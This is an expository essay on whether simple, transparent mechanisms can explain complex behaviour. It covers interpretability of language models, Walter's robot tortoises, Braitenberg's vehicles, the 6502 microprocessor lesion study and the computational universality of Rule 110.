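# Whether transparent mechanisms can explain complex behaviour, and why learned systems resist such explanation

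## What it means for a mechanism to explain behaviour

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts and how they work together. Biologists explain nerve signals this way, and engineers explain engines this way. Whether anyone can do the same for artificial intelligence systems that learn from data is an open question. A thermostat is easy to explain mechanistically. It switches the heating on when the room gets colder than a set temperature and off when it gets warmer. For ordinary purposes, that rule and the room's temperature are enough to predict and explain what the thermostat does. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, also follows a fixed procedure. It turns text into numbers, combines them with a vast store of other numbers called weights, which earlier training has set, and produces the next piece of text. Someone with a copy of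 the model can print every weight and redo the whole calculation, but generally cannot explain why the model gave one answer and not another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the study of learned systems a strange science. Its researchers can measure everything exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number they like, which no biologist can do with a cell, yet understanding "remains elusive". Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute this to how the systems are made. An automatic procedure adjusts a language model's weights until its answers improve, so nobody designs its way of answering. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the algorithm's physical implementation. A thermostat's designer knows all three before it is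 built. With a language model, people know the implementation exactly but have to discover the algorithm afterwards by experiment.

### White-box access and white-box models

In arguments about "black boxes" in AI, people often confuse being able to look inside a system with understanding what they see. White-box access is the ability to look inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it as full access to a system's weights, activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) and gradients (how much a small change in each number would alter the result), along with the freedom to train the system further. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs.

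A white-box model is one whose working a person can read and follow from input to output, such as a points system for loan applications that fits on an index card. A model can fail to be a white box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated to follow, and disclosure solves only the first problem. A lender's secret ten-line formula is a black box, but it would become a white box if a court ordered the lender to disclose it. A company that publishes all the weights of a language model gives everyone white-box access to it, but the model is still a black box because it is too complicated to follow.

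Casper and colleagues make a good but limited case for giving auditors access to an AI system's internals. A system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to learn its behaviour by trying them. It may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the tests can patch the outputs for those cases. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and they call the claim unsubstantiated. Even with access to the internals, however, an auditor would still have to work out what the system's parameters do.

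The terms "black box" and "white box" come from electronics and from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) used the name "Black Box theory" for the study of systems that an observer cannot fully inspect. Norbert Wiener defined both terms in the preface to the 1961 edition of his *Cybernetics* (1948). His black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, but whose structure the observer need not know. His white box is one whose builders fixed the relation between input and output according to a definite structural plan. Wiener also described how to copy a black box by feeding the same random noise into it and a set of white boxes, then adjusting the contribution of each white box until together they behave as the black box does. He remarked that the copy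 may look nothing like the original inside, which means that even a perfect imitation of a system's behaviour does not reveal its mechanism.

### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The standard modern account comes from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its example is the signal between two nerve cells: one cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the binding changes that cell's electrical state. If this is written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is. Later philosophers loosened the definition, and the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms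 in Science* (2015) reports as broadly adopted no longer requires regularity, so a mechanism may work only once.

By this standard, the thermostat's rule explains less than it first appeared to. It is what philosophers call a phenomenal model, a description that relates inputs to outputs. In an old wall thermostat, the mechanism is a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals shrink at different rates as the room cools, so the strip bends until it closes an electrical contact and starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back. In a digital thermostat, a chip carries out the comparison, so the rule itself is a fair description of the mechanism. The same is true of most computer programs, which is why it seems natural to look for a mechanism in the form of an algorithm inside a language model.

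The encyclopedia also lists norms that scientists hold mechanistic explanations to. An explanation should do more than redescribe the behaviour, as when someone says that a drug causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power. It should include what is relevant and leave out the rest, describe how the thing actually works and not just how it might, be complete enough for the purpose, and make sense to people with the right background. A printout of a language model's weights is correct and complete, but it fails on relevance and intelligibility. A fluent story about why the model answered as it did can be relevant and intelligible but incorrect or incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps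 also match what the model computes at each stage. Wiener's copied box could produce the same outputs through different steps.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as life scientists study organisms, by breaking them into working parts and experimenting on the parts. Their example is CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, and a method that merely highlighted the label as influential would not have explained it. Researchers found units inside the network that respond to both images and text, and this discovery made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

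Researchers disagree about how many correct mechanistic explanations a network can have. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true way of dividing a network into parts. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms, and the right level of description depends on what one wants to do. A neuroscientist, for example, can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a basic event or ask how the cell's ion channels produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a network has a unique underlying explanation. The two positions may be closer than they look, since accounts at different levels of detail can both match what the network computes, while a wrong account does not match it at any level.

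### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three properties that are all called transparency.

*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A model has it if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type, so Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. He argued that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree reaches each prediction through a series of questions, and that series can be short even when the tree is enormous, so a person can check a single decision without surveying the whole model. "Reasonable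 time" is vague, but a language model exceeds any plausible limit. One with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications for each piece of text, and a person doing one a second without sleep would need about 32 years.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warned that such meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the number attached to vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes information about old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the number is positive, a reader could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

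*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Nobody had such a guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. This property reveals little about the finished model, and later authors have not always used the term in Lipton's sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's three labels but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that definition comes close to including any language model with published weights, which Lipton's would exclude.

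Lipton observed that humans are not transparent in any of these ways. People explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanations of black-box models are similar, in that a separate method explains a decision the model has already made. Lipton described a system in which one model chose moves in a game while another learned to describe its strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. These descriptions could sound plausible but be wrong about the first model.

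### How short a description can be

There is a limit to what simple mechanisms can explain, and stating it requires a measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Thirty-two characters that repeat "ab" can be produced by a short program that prints "ab" sixteen times. For thirty-two characters picked at random, the shortest program will almost certainly have to contain the string itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed constant, because a program in one language can be run in another by adding a translator of fixed length. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, but an ordinary file compressor gives an upper estimate. Most strings have no short description because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in five hundred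 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

Now take any mechanism that works by fixed rules, and write down a record of its behaviour. One way to describe the record is to describe the mechanism, add everything that entered from outside (including the starting state), and say how long it ran. So:

shortest description of the behaviour ≤ length of the mechanism + length of what came in from outside + log₂(number of steps) + a small overhead

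Running time adds very little to the length of a description. Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the state of a deterministic system follows from its initial state and the number of steps t, and that writing down t takes only about log t bits. A million steps add about twenty bits. Whatever a short program produces from a short input therefore has a short description, however complicated it looks. If a behaviour has no short description, either the mechanism is long or the complexity came from outside it.

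A behaviour can have a short description that nobody could find by watching it. Even with the description, we may not be able to predict the behaviour, because some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the outcome is to run every step. Description length also differs from what people ordinarily call complexity. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee and cream. The cup is easy to describe when the cream floats on top and when it is fully mixed, but the swirls in between strike people as complex. Yet disorder is highest in the mixed cup, and random strings have the greatest description length although they contain nothing of interest. Description length is useful mainly for ruling simple explanations in or out.

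### Where the complexity comes from

The inequality leaves three places to look.

Complex behaviour may come from a mechanism's surroundings. A thermostat logged once a minute over a ninety-day winter produces 129,600 entries of "on" and "off" in no obvious pattern. The variation comes from the weather, cooking and people who leave doors open. Given the temperature record, a one-line rule reproduces the entire log.

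Complex behaviour may come from repeating a simple rule. Stephen Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30, a cellular automaton in which a fixed rule repeatedly recolours a row of cells. Much of the pattern it produces from a single black cell looks random, but the rule and the starting row determine all of it. The complexity is only apparent, in the sense that the full description stays short.

Complex behaviour may also come from *stored knowledge*. The procedure for finding a number in a telephone directory fits in a sentence, but explaining which number someone finds requires the directory itself. A language model's weights take up far more space than the program that uses them, so an explanation of the model's answers has to include the information in the weights, or a summary of it.

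The harder question is whether a summary exists. According to one argument, some learned knowledge is incompressible, so any short account of it must be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are inclined to disagree, reasoning that a network that does well on data it has never seen must have picked up regularities, which allow a shorter description. But understanding needs more than compression, since a compressed file is short and explains nothing. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism adds the assumption that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn. They present it as a conjecture and say that explaining networks mechanistically is intractable without it.

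### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

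A network's weights determine what it computes, so two networks with the same layout can do unrelated jobs if their weights differ. Kästner and Crook describe millions or even billions of weights, all contributing together to the result. A single neuron often has no clear meaning of its own, perhaps because networks store overlapping features of their input, which lets them store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

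Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers, by a method called gradient descent. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with other examples an enormous number of times, and nobody assigns a task to any neuron during the process.

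Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A preliminary step cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training, and also takes account of the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so each token's vector gradually accumulates information about its context.

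One part of a layer is an ordinary neural network of the kind described above, which processes each token's vector separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token, attention uses learned weights to compute three new vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the model multiplies its query entry by entry with the key of that token and of each earlier one, adding up the products to get a score for each key. A standard formula turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to one. The model averages the value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the token's vector. In "Anna locked the door because she", for instance, the query for "she" might closely match the key for "Anna", which would add information about Anna to the vector for "she". The proportions vary with the text, although the weights used to compute them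 stay fixed. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry out this process in parallel, each with its own weights.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the process again to get the next one. The code for the whole procedure takes a few hundred lines, and everything else in the model is weights.

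## Simple robots, and why analysis is harder than construction

A robot with a few working parts can behave in ways that look purposeful, even lifelike. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built two such robots in the late 1940s to test an idea about brains. He could not copy the ten billion cells he estimated a human brain to have, so he began with two elements. He suspected that the brain's abilities came less from the number of cells than from the variety of ways to connect them. He calculated that the number of ways to connect a thousand elements has about 300,000 digits, which is roughly the result if each element either does or does not drive each of the others.

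### Walter's tortoises

Walter called his robots tortoises, because of their shells, and named the first pair Elmer and Elsie. Each had a front wheel that drove and steered, and two free wheels behind. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, counted two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. One receptor was a photocell on the steering column, which always faced the same way as the front wheel. The other was a switch that closed when something pushed the shell or a slope tipped it. The "nerve cells" were two vacuum tubes that amplified the photocell's signal one after the other. The effectors were two motors, one that drove the front wheel and one that turned the steering column, always in the same direction.

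Each tube controls a relay, which is an electrically operated switch. A relay feeds the driving motor when it is on and the steering motor when it is off, and the first relay delivers only about half as much current as the second. Most of the tortoise's behaviour follows from this arrangement:

- In the dark, the first relay is on and the second is off. The tortoise drives at half speed while the steering column turns at full speed, so it travels in loops and the photocell sweeps the room.
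- Moderate light, after amplification by both tubes, switches the second relay on. Both relays now feed the driving motor, the steering stops, and the tortoise runs at full speed in roughly the direction of the light.
- Bright light needs only one stage of amplification to switch the first relay off. The steering starts again at half speed, and the tortoise swerves away.
- When the shell hits something, its switch connects the output of the second tube to the input of the first. The circuit then flips back and forth between its dark and bright-light states about once a second, and the tortoise turns and shoves until it is clear. Light does not attract it in the meantime.

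*The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reproduces Walter's operating notes in full. They describe a robot tortoise that approached a lamp, veered off and went looking for a dimmer one. It pushed lightweight obstacles aside, sometimes leaving them neatly along the wall. When it started midway between two equal lamps, it did not get stuck, because its turning photocell detected one lamp before the other. Walter called this free will, "in the sense of unpredictability". In front of a mirror the tortoise flickered and jigged. Its headlamp went out whenever the photocell detected a light, so the headlamp's reflection switched it off, and it came on again once the reflection disappeared, repeating the cycle. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition.

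There was also a hutch with a lamp and a battery charger. With a fresh battery, the amplifiers were meant to be sensitive enough for the lamp to repel the tortoise. As the battery ran down, their sensitivity would fall and the tortoise would drive straight in. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked completely, and after the lamp set fire to the first hutch, the replacement never got a charger.

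Holland also examined Walter's long-exposure photographs, in which a candle on the tortoise's back traced its path. Some of them do not match the descriptions that apparently belong to them. One shows Elsie circling a lamp, supposedly because her response to bright light kept her at an ideal distance. Holland could not tell from the path whether that response had occurred, since Elsie could have left the same track through ordinary approach and scanning if she had simply failed to reach the lamp. In the mirror photograph, the brightest light near the photocell was the reflected candle, which did not switch on and off, and the path looks more like repeated approaches and collisions than the mirror dance Walter described. Even with the circuit diagram and Walter's own notes, Holland could not always tell what state of the circuit had produced a path.

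### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described machines of this kind as thought experiments in his book *Vehicles* (1984). Cosma Shalizi points out in a review of the book that all of them could be built, and that some very similar devices existed in the 1940s and 1950s. The first vehicle has one sensor and one motor, and goes faster the more its sensor detects. The next four have a sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of two rear wheels. They differ in whether the wires run straight back or cross to the opposite wheel, and in whether a signal speeds the wheel up or slows it down.

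A small calculation shows why the crossing matters. Suppose the sensors are 14 centimetres apart, as are the wheels, and a lamp stands ahead and to the left, 30 centimetres from the left sensor and 40 from the right. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so the left sensor receives (40/30)² = 16/9 times as much light as the right, and in suitable units the sensors read 16 and 9. Suppose also that each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equals the reading it receives.

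With straight wires, the left wheel runs at 16 and the right wheel at 9. The left wheel travels farther, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Its rate of turn is the difference in wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels, which gives (16 − 9)/14 = 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. Crossing the wires swaps the speeds, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at the same rate. It also accelerates as it approaches, because a sensor 15 centimetres from the lamp reads 64, four times its reading at 30 centimetres.

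In the two vehicles whose signals slow the wheels, each wheel runs at a speed of 20 minus the reading it receives, and stops if the result is zero or less.

| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | straight | speeds wheel up | 16 | 9 | away from lamp | coward |
| 2b | crossed | speeds wheel up | 9 | 16 | towards lamp | aggressive |
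| 3a | straight | slows wheel down | 4 | 11 | towards lamp | loves the source |
| 3b | crossed | slows wheel down | 11 | 4 | away from lamp | explorer |

Vehicle 3a stops facing the lamp, about 27 centimetres away, where both sensors read 20. Vehicle 3b turns away and speeds up as the light fades.

Braitenberg chose psychological words on purpose. He wrote that Vehicle 2b hits sources "as if it wanted to destroy them", according to teaching notes from the University of Sussex. He then described a vehicle with four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, and told readers they would have to admit that it had values and even knowledge. Yet everything it does comes from a few wires like those in the table. In another variation, a wheel speeds up as the light grows but slows down again beyond a certain brightness. This vehicle may approach a lamp, turn away, circle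 back and turn away again. According to the Sussex notes, connections like these can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running the vehicle. The notes also mention that the early vehicles easily get stuck in corners, which is less lifelike.

### Simon's ant

Much of what looks complicated in these machines' behaviour comes from the room they are in. A robot with the same circuit takes one path around a single lamp and a very different one among furniture, mirrors and other robots. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used an ant to make the general point in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The ant, walking home across a beach, angles across a steep little dune and detours around a pebble, and a sketch of its path would be irregular and hard to describe. Simon imagined showing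 the sketch to a friend, who might mistake it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat tacking upwind between islands.

Simon proposed that the ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of its path largely reflects the complexity of the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same place might take much the same route. Simon mentioned Walter's robot and suggested designing one the size of an ant, with a few rules such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and detouring around obstacles it could not cross. He treated the ant's simplicity as an empirical hypothesis, which is true if a few simple properties are enough to account for what the ant does on a given beach. An ant's cells are complicated, but Simon thought most of that detail might not affect the route.

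Simon also made the same claim about human beings, but he preferred to count the large amount of information people hold in memory as part of the environment to which they adapt. This is a reasonable way to separate a general-purpose thinking mechanism from what it has learned, but it also moves a large part of the complexity out of the system by definition. Like the telephone directory, the memories still belong in any explanation of a particular answer.

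### Uphill analysis

Braitenberg called the general lesson of his vehicles the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is easy to invent a machine and watch what it does, but much harder to work out what is inside a machine by watching it. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a student exercise, quotes his two reasons. The first is that different mechanisms can behave identically, as with Wiener's copied box, so nobody can be sure which one is inside without opening the box. The second is that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity."

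The first reason is sound, and Walter had already worked out a simple case of it. He listed seven ways in which two cells, A and B, could operate: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. Walter wrote that an observer can recognise the first four by watching but has to interfere with the system to identify the last three.

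The fact that many mechanisms fit the same behaviour does not explain why observers tend to guess one that is too complex, since they might just as well guess one that is too simple. Simon's ant offers an explanation, because an observer who looks only at the ant's path and forgets the beach will attribute the beach's complexity to the ant. The tortoises' reputation fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence. *M. speculatrix*, a web page on the tortoises' history, collects press reports, including one from 1948 about a robot tortoise that liked company and recognised voices, apparently published before Walter had built it. Walter encouraged such stories, so they reveal little about what people conclude from behaviour alone. The Swarthmore exercise comes closer to testing this. Students show three people a simulation of three robots with the same light-seeking program, two of them carrying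 lamps, and note whether the viewers describe wants and likes or imagine more elaborate controls than the robots have.

### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether full access to a machine's internals makes it easy to analyse. They used a processor that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. The team used this wiring diagram to write a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. It gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

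Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten simulated seconds each, with nobody playing. They treated the games as an animal's behaviours and the processor's transistors as its brain cells, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience. They also knew what a good answer would look like, since computer science students learn how processors work as undergraduates. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

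Jonas and Kording modelled their lesion experiment on studies of brain damage. They jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and jamming any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude from the last group, as a neuroscientist might, that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. Those transistors carry out elementary operations, such as steps in an addition, that only one of the games needed while starting up. Adding a fourth game would probably change which transistors are in the group.

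Here the analyst's mistake is to guess too simple a mechanism, the opposite of the error Braitenberg warned about. No transistor could have been the right answer anyway, because all three games run on the same processor, and a program stored in memory outside it makes one of them *Donkey Kong*. The lesion experiment searched the mechanism for something that was in the stored knowledge, another of the three places where complexity can come from.

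The other methods also found real patterns, but most of them did not help explain how the chip works. In the part of the chip that holds three registers, an algorithm sorted transistors by their connections and found several "cell types", such as transistors that store a value and transistors that invert a signal. The chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups did not show how it computes. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as cells in the visual system respond to particular images. Jonas and Kording showed five of these transistors and knew from the chip's design that none had a direct role in setting the brightness.

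They then looked at transistors in groups. During the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*, almost all pairs among 64 transistors were at most weakly correlated. A model that treated the transistors as independent, as the weak correlations suggested, failed badly to predict how many would switch together. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed.

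Granger causality came closer to the truth. This method tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another, and researchers use it to infer which brain regions influence which. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic) and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. But it also wrongly suggested that two independent parts of the decoder communicate during *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*.

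Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter, but finding them does not explain what the processor does with an instruction. The patterns would also have been harder to identify without the list of known signals.

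### Better methods, or a better level

The study supports Braitenberg's law more strongly than his vehicles do, because Jonas and Kording had complete white-box access and could change any part. But it does not show that a microprocessor is beyond analysis. They described their use of the methods as naïve and suggested several improvements. If they had controlled the chip's code so that it repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions would have been much more informative. They might also have compared several processors, or used methods that look for a hierarchy of parts. If they had started out knowing that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

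The last suggestion seems the most promising, but it relies on knowledge from chip design, since the analyst must already know what an adder is. Other authors have also blamed the lack of a guiding theory. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) tells of a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She discovers that the video card is necessary for video but still does not know how a computer works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) returns to the 6502 result and concludes that "a structural theory of function" is missing.

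Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argue that such studies begin at the wrong level. They draw on David Marr, who compared understanding perception through neurons to understanding a bird's flight by studying only feathers. They think researchers should first break the behaviour into component tasks, then work out what algorithm could perform them, and only then look for that algorithm in the hardware. They point to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its nerve cells and connections but still cannot explain everything it does. The advice is good for the chip, because nobody who knew what an adder does would explain addition transistor by transistor.

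Whether this works for another system depends on whether that system has a convenient level of description. The 6502 has one because a small team of engineers designed it in modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a similar hierarchy can summarise the brain. A convenient description must also get the circuit's intermediate steps right. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) illustrates this with the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into frequencies. It gives the same results as slower methods but differs from them in the pattern of its steps.

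### How far the robots generalise

The tortoises and vehicles show that complicated behaviour can come from a simple mechanism, but not that it always does, or even usually. Walter and Braitenberg started with small machines and looked for lifelike behaviour in them, so they could not have found behaviour that needs a large machine. Walter soon reached the limits of his own circuit. He had listed thirteen attributes that a model animal should have, among them exploration, goal-seeking and free will. Two tubes were not enough for six of them, including memory, learning and the recognition of forms, and he built a separate learning circuit.

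## Cellular automata and the limits of knowing the rule

Much of the variety in the tortoises' behaviour came from the room around them, but a cellular automaton has no surroundings. It consists of a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and a rule that sets every cell's next state from its own present state and its neighbours'. All the cells change at once, and nothing enters from outside after the start, so everything that happens comes from applying the rule repeatedly to the starting pattern. That makes cellular automata a good place to find out how much people know about a system when they know its mechanism completely.

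### Rule 110 by hand

The simplest interesting automata have a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on itself and the cells to its left and right. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. This is Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
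|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the bottom row, since 01101110 is the binary form of 110. In words, a 0 turns into a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, a 1 turns into a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s, and every other cell stays as it is. From a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the first seven steps go like this:

```
start    0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
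step 1   0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
step 2   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
step 3   0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
step 4   0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
step 5   0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
step 6   0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
step 7   1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

Step 2 has three 1s in a row. The left one has a 0 before it and a 1 after it (011), so it stays 1 in step 3. The middle one has a 1 on each side (111), so it becomes 0. The right one has a 1 before it and a 0 after it (110), so it stays 1. The 0 just before the group has a 1 to its right (001), so it becomes 1, and the result is 1101.

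The pattern grows one cell to the left at each step and never to the right. Over hundreds of steps it turns into a regular background with small patterns, called gliders, that drift across it at different speeds and collide.

### How Rule 110 can carry out any computation

In 1985 Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 can do any computation that a computer can, and he later asked an assistant, Matthew Cook, to work out the details. Wolfram recalls in *Some Historical Notes* that after a few months Cook was increasingly sure that nobody would ever prove it. Wolfram told him to keep trying. Cook wrote software for designing structures in Rule 110, used it to find the main parts of a proof in 1994, and published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

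"Any computation" here means any computation that a Turing machine can perform. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a finite table of instructions, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Computer scientists accept that some Turing machine can calculate whatever can be calculated by following instructions. Cook had to show that for every Turing machine there is a starting row from which Rule 110 reproduces the machine's work. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) sets out steps a programmer could follow to translate a Turing machine into such a row.

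The recipe begins by turning the Turing machine into a tag system, which holds a string of symbols. At each step, the system deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of the string and adds some to the end. The first deleted symbol alone determines which symbols the system adds.

Cook then converts the tag system into a cyclic tag system, a more primitive system he invented for the proof. It has a string of 0s and 1s and a list of strings that it uses in rotation. At each step, the system deletes the first symbol of its string, adds the current list entry to the end if that symbol was a 1, and moves to the next entry. With the list (10, 1) and the starting string 1, the string goes from 1 to 10, 01, 1, 1, 10 and so on, repeating every four steps. To imitate a tag system, Cook writes each of its symbols as a row of 0s containing a single 1, placed so that the 1 reaches the front just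 when the rotation reaches the entry for that symbol. Empty entries ensure that the symbols the tag system deletes without using add nothing to the string.

In the last stage, gliders represent the 0s and 1s. The middle of the starting row holds the string, and the right side holds the endlessly repeated list, whose entries travel towards the middle. If the front of an entry hits a 1, the entry passes through as new data, but a 0 erases it. The left side sends in a regular stream of other gliders, which Cook calls ossifiers, to fix the new symbols in place. He builds the row from twelve kinds of block that fit together along zigzag edges, and he has to space the ossifiers widely enough that none arrives early and hits the wrong thing.

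The proof requires those endlessly repeating patterns on both sides. According to the *Rule 110* page on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, nobody knows whether the rule can compute as much from a finite pattern on an empty row.

In Cook's construction, the program is in the starting row rather than in Rule 110 itself, and he notes that translation makes the program much larger. The rule takes eight bits to describe, and the starting row accounts for nearly all the rest of the description. Similarly, the 6502 processor ran *Donkey Kong* from a program that was not part of the processor. Someone who has memorised the rule's eight entries knows what happens to any three cells, but almost nothing about what a particular run will do.

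For some questions about a run, no general method can find the answer. Cook arranged his translation of Turing machines into starting rows so that the sequence 01101001101000 appears if and only if the machine eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it halts. In modern terms, suppose a program could always test this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "never halts". The test is wrong about this program whichever answer it gives, so no such test can exist. A method that could determine, for every starting row, whether those fourteen digits ever appear under Rule 110 would also decide whether any machine halts, because anyone could translate the machine into a row and apply the method.

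This rules out a single method that works for all starting rows, though particular rows can be easy. A row of all 0s never changes, for example, so the sequence never appears. If the sequence does appear in some run, running the automaton for long enough will reveal it, but running the automaton can never establish that the sequence will not appear.

### An account, a prediction and a guarantee

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run it. Some processes look complicated but are not irreducible. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* introduces the rule as a school fashion, in which pupils wear a hat if exactly one of the classmates beside them wore one in the previous lesson. From a random start the result looks chaotic, but when the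 number of steps is a power of two, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells that many places away was 1 at the start, and 0 otherwise. A cell's state after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps can therefore be found by checking two cells of the starting row, while filling in every cell that might have affected it would take about 550 billion updates.

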